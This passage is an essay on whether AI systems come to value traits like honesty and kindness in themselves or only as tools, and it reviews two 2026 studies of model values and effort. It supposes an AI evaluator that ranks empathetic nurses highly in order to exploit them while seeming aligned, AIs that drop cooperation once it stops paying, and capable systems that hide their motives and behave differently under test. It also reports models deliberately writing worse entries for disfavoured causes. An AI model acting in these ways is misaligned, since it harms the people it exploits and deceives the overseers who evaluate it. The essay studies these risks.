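Suppose one supplier delivers 95% of orders on time and another delivers 80%, and each late delivery costs the AI $100. The first supplier saves it $15 per order on average, so it should be willing to pay her up to $15 more. If the AI then builds a warehouse that reduces the cost of a late delivery to $2, the difference is worth only 30 cents. The AI now has almost no reason to prefer the first supplier, even though she is as reliable as before and a person who admired her for keeping her word would have no reason to change their mind.

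The AI might even seek out a quality for reasons we would find repellent. Suppose the hospital tells an evaluator to reduce staffing costs, and the evaluator finds that empathetic nurses are easier to talk into unpaid overtime because they can't bear to leave patients waiting. It would then rank empathetic applicants highly, as a good manager would, but in order to exploit them once they were hired. If the hospital looked only at the rankings, the evaluator would seem to share its values.

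*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, also from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI that found reliability useful probably wouldn't come to value it for its own sake. Humans enjoy finding things out, which leads us to learn facts that later prove useful. A capable AI could instead estimate how useful information might be and investigate when the expected benefit was high enough. Similarly, a chess player can protect pawns when that helps them win, without being fond of pawns. The essay extends this argument to most human drives, including honour and friendship. An AI that wanted only to make titanium cubes would have no reason to start valuing friendship, because doing so would lead it to make fewer cubes.

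The essay concedes that language models may mix useful strategies into their final values, as humans did. Suppose developers train a system on thousands of tasks that go better when it works with honest people. The training could produce a system that calculates when honesty is useful, or one that simply prefers honest people, and both might do equally well on the tasks. They would behave differently only when honesty stopped being useful.

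Bostrom describes another way for a useful strategy to become a final goal. An AI may miss out on good deals if nobody trusts it to keep its promises. If others can inspect its goals, it could make keeping its promises a final goal and let them verify the change. Armstrong notes that an AI skilled in cooperation would stop cooperating once it no longer benefited, but an AI that had changed its goals in this way would have given up that option. Bostrom also argues that agents generally have a reason to preserve their final goals, since they are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it later.

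This gives an AI a reason to become trustworthy, at least while it needs partners who can check its goals. It doesn't give the AI a reason to care about the people it makes promises to, or to prefer trustworthy people when it isn't making a deal with them.

### What models say they value

Researchers can't yet test a superintelligent AI, but they can check whether today's models act on the values they express. For *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit about work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote possible responses, each meant to express one of the ten values in Schwartz's theory. The researchers arranged the responses into 15,000 four-option questions.

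Ten models, five from American companies and five from Chinese ones, answered these questions and a standard questionnaire about their values. The researchers recruited 55 Americans to complete the questionnaire and answer around 110 of the questions, and kept the results of the 47 who passed attention checks. For each model and person, they calculated how often the chosen response expressed each value.

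| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between pairs in the advice questions (correlation) | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.79 to 0.98 |
| Match between questionnaire and advice (correlation) | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The models' choices were almost identical but only loosely matched their self-descriptions. People showed a similar gap.

The method partly explains why the models looked more uniform than the people. Most models answered each of the 15,000 questions in five different wordings, so chance hardly affected their scores. For a person who picks a certain value in 10% of 107 questions, chance alone typically shifts the result by about 3 percentage points. The average of all 47 people's choices correlated with the models' average at 0.99, so the models resembled the average person, and individuals naturally vary around that average.

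The quality of the options may also explain much of the agreement. In one question, a parent is upset that an ex-partner plans to introduce their son to a new girlfriend without discussing it first. The options include arranging a meeting to clarify what they had agreed and reminding the ex-partner of the family's traditions. Someone who cares deeply about tradition might still recommend the meeting because it seems more likely to help. If the options that express some values are usually better advice, everyone will choose them often, whatever values they report on a questionnaire. This would produce both the agreement between models and the gap between stated values and choices.

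The questionnaire results are also hard to interpret. The models ranked self-direction, benevolence and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature) highest and gave little weight to stimulation. But Zhang and colleagues used a different survey and found that stimulation was among the closed models' strongest values far more often than benevolence was.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues gave four of the models a value and asked which option expressed it best. The models were right 88.7% of the time on average, but only about 83.5% of the time for benevolence. Accuracy fell when the researchers instead told them to answer as a person who strongly held that value. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest drop, an average of 3.9%. The researchers interpret this as resistance to playing a role, but some of the drop may come from playing the role realistically, since a person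 who values achievement doesn't always choose the most ambitious option.

### What models will work for

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models try harder for outcomes they seem to prefer. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness, saving 60 giant pandas or adopting a certain policy. As in earlier work on elicited utilities, a single scale of value accounted for each model's choices well, predicting 94.4% of the choices not used to fit it.

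The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese into English. The researchers presented each task as a competition and told the model that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. In one version of the prompt, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two entries without knowing which outcome each had been written for.

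| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The result for preferred outcomes, based on 8,400 pairs of entries, is statistically indistinguishable from 50%. The data don't rule out an advantage of three or four percentage points, but that is far less than the effect of urging the models to do well. None of the seven models showed a clear effect in any of the four tasks. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

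Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices don't show that a model has desires that motivate it as ours do. Their result is good evidence against treating an elicited utility as a general measure of what a model will work for. But the preferred outcomes may have had no effect for other reasons. The models may not have believed that a sponsor existed. They may also have written as conscientious professionals do, just as a good translator works equally well for a client who supports a less worthy charity.

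The results for harmful outcomes show that consequences can sometimes affect a model's work. The researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and the models wrote worse entries when winning would support those causes. This looks more like a motive than anything else in the experiment, though it may be a milder form of the refusals that models learn in post-training.

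The missing effect on effort may matter less for an evaluator than it seems. An evaluator's job is to choose between people, so its choices are already actions. If a model picks the kinder applicant in every comparison, a hospital using it will hire kinder nurses, even if the model wouldn't write a better essay to help them. A model that valued patients of one nationality above others could also do harm just by ranking patients for treatment.

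Neither experiment provides much evidence about the motives of more capable systems. Huang and colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and Zhou and Ackerman left out the latest frontier models because of the cost. They accept that future models, or models in other settings, might pursue their preferences. A system trained to achieve goals over weeks of work would have more opportunity to develop motives that persist from one task to the next.

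Such a system might also be harder to test. If it had motives its developers would object to, it would have a reason to hide them, and it might be able to tell a test from real work. Good answers would then be weaker evidence of good motives than the same answers from a simpler model. The hospital could learn more by creating situations where caring about people conflicts with the evaluator's target. For example, the hospital could reward the evaluator for cutting costs, let it discover that empathetic nurses will work unpaid overtime, and see whether it takes advantage of them when nobody seems likely to check.
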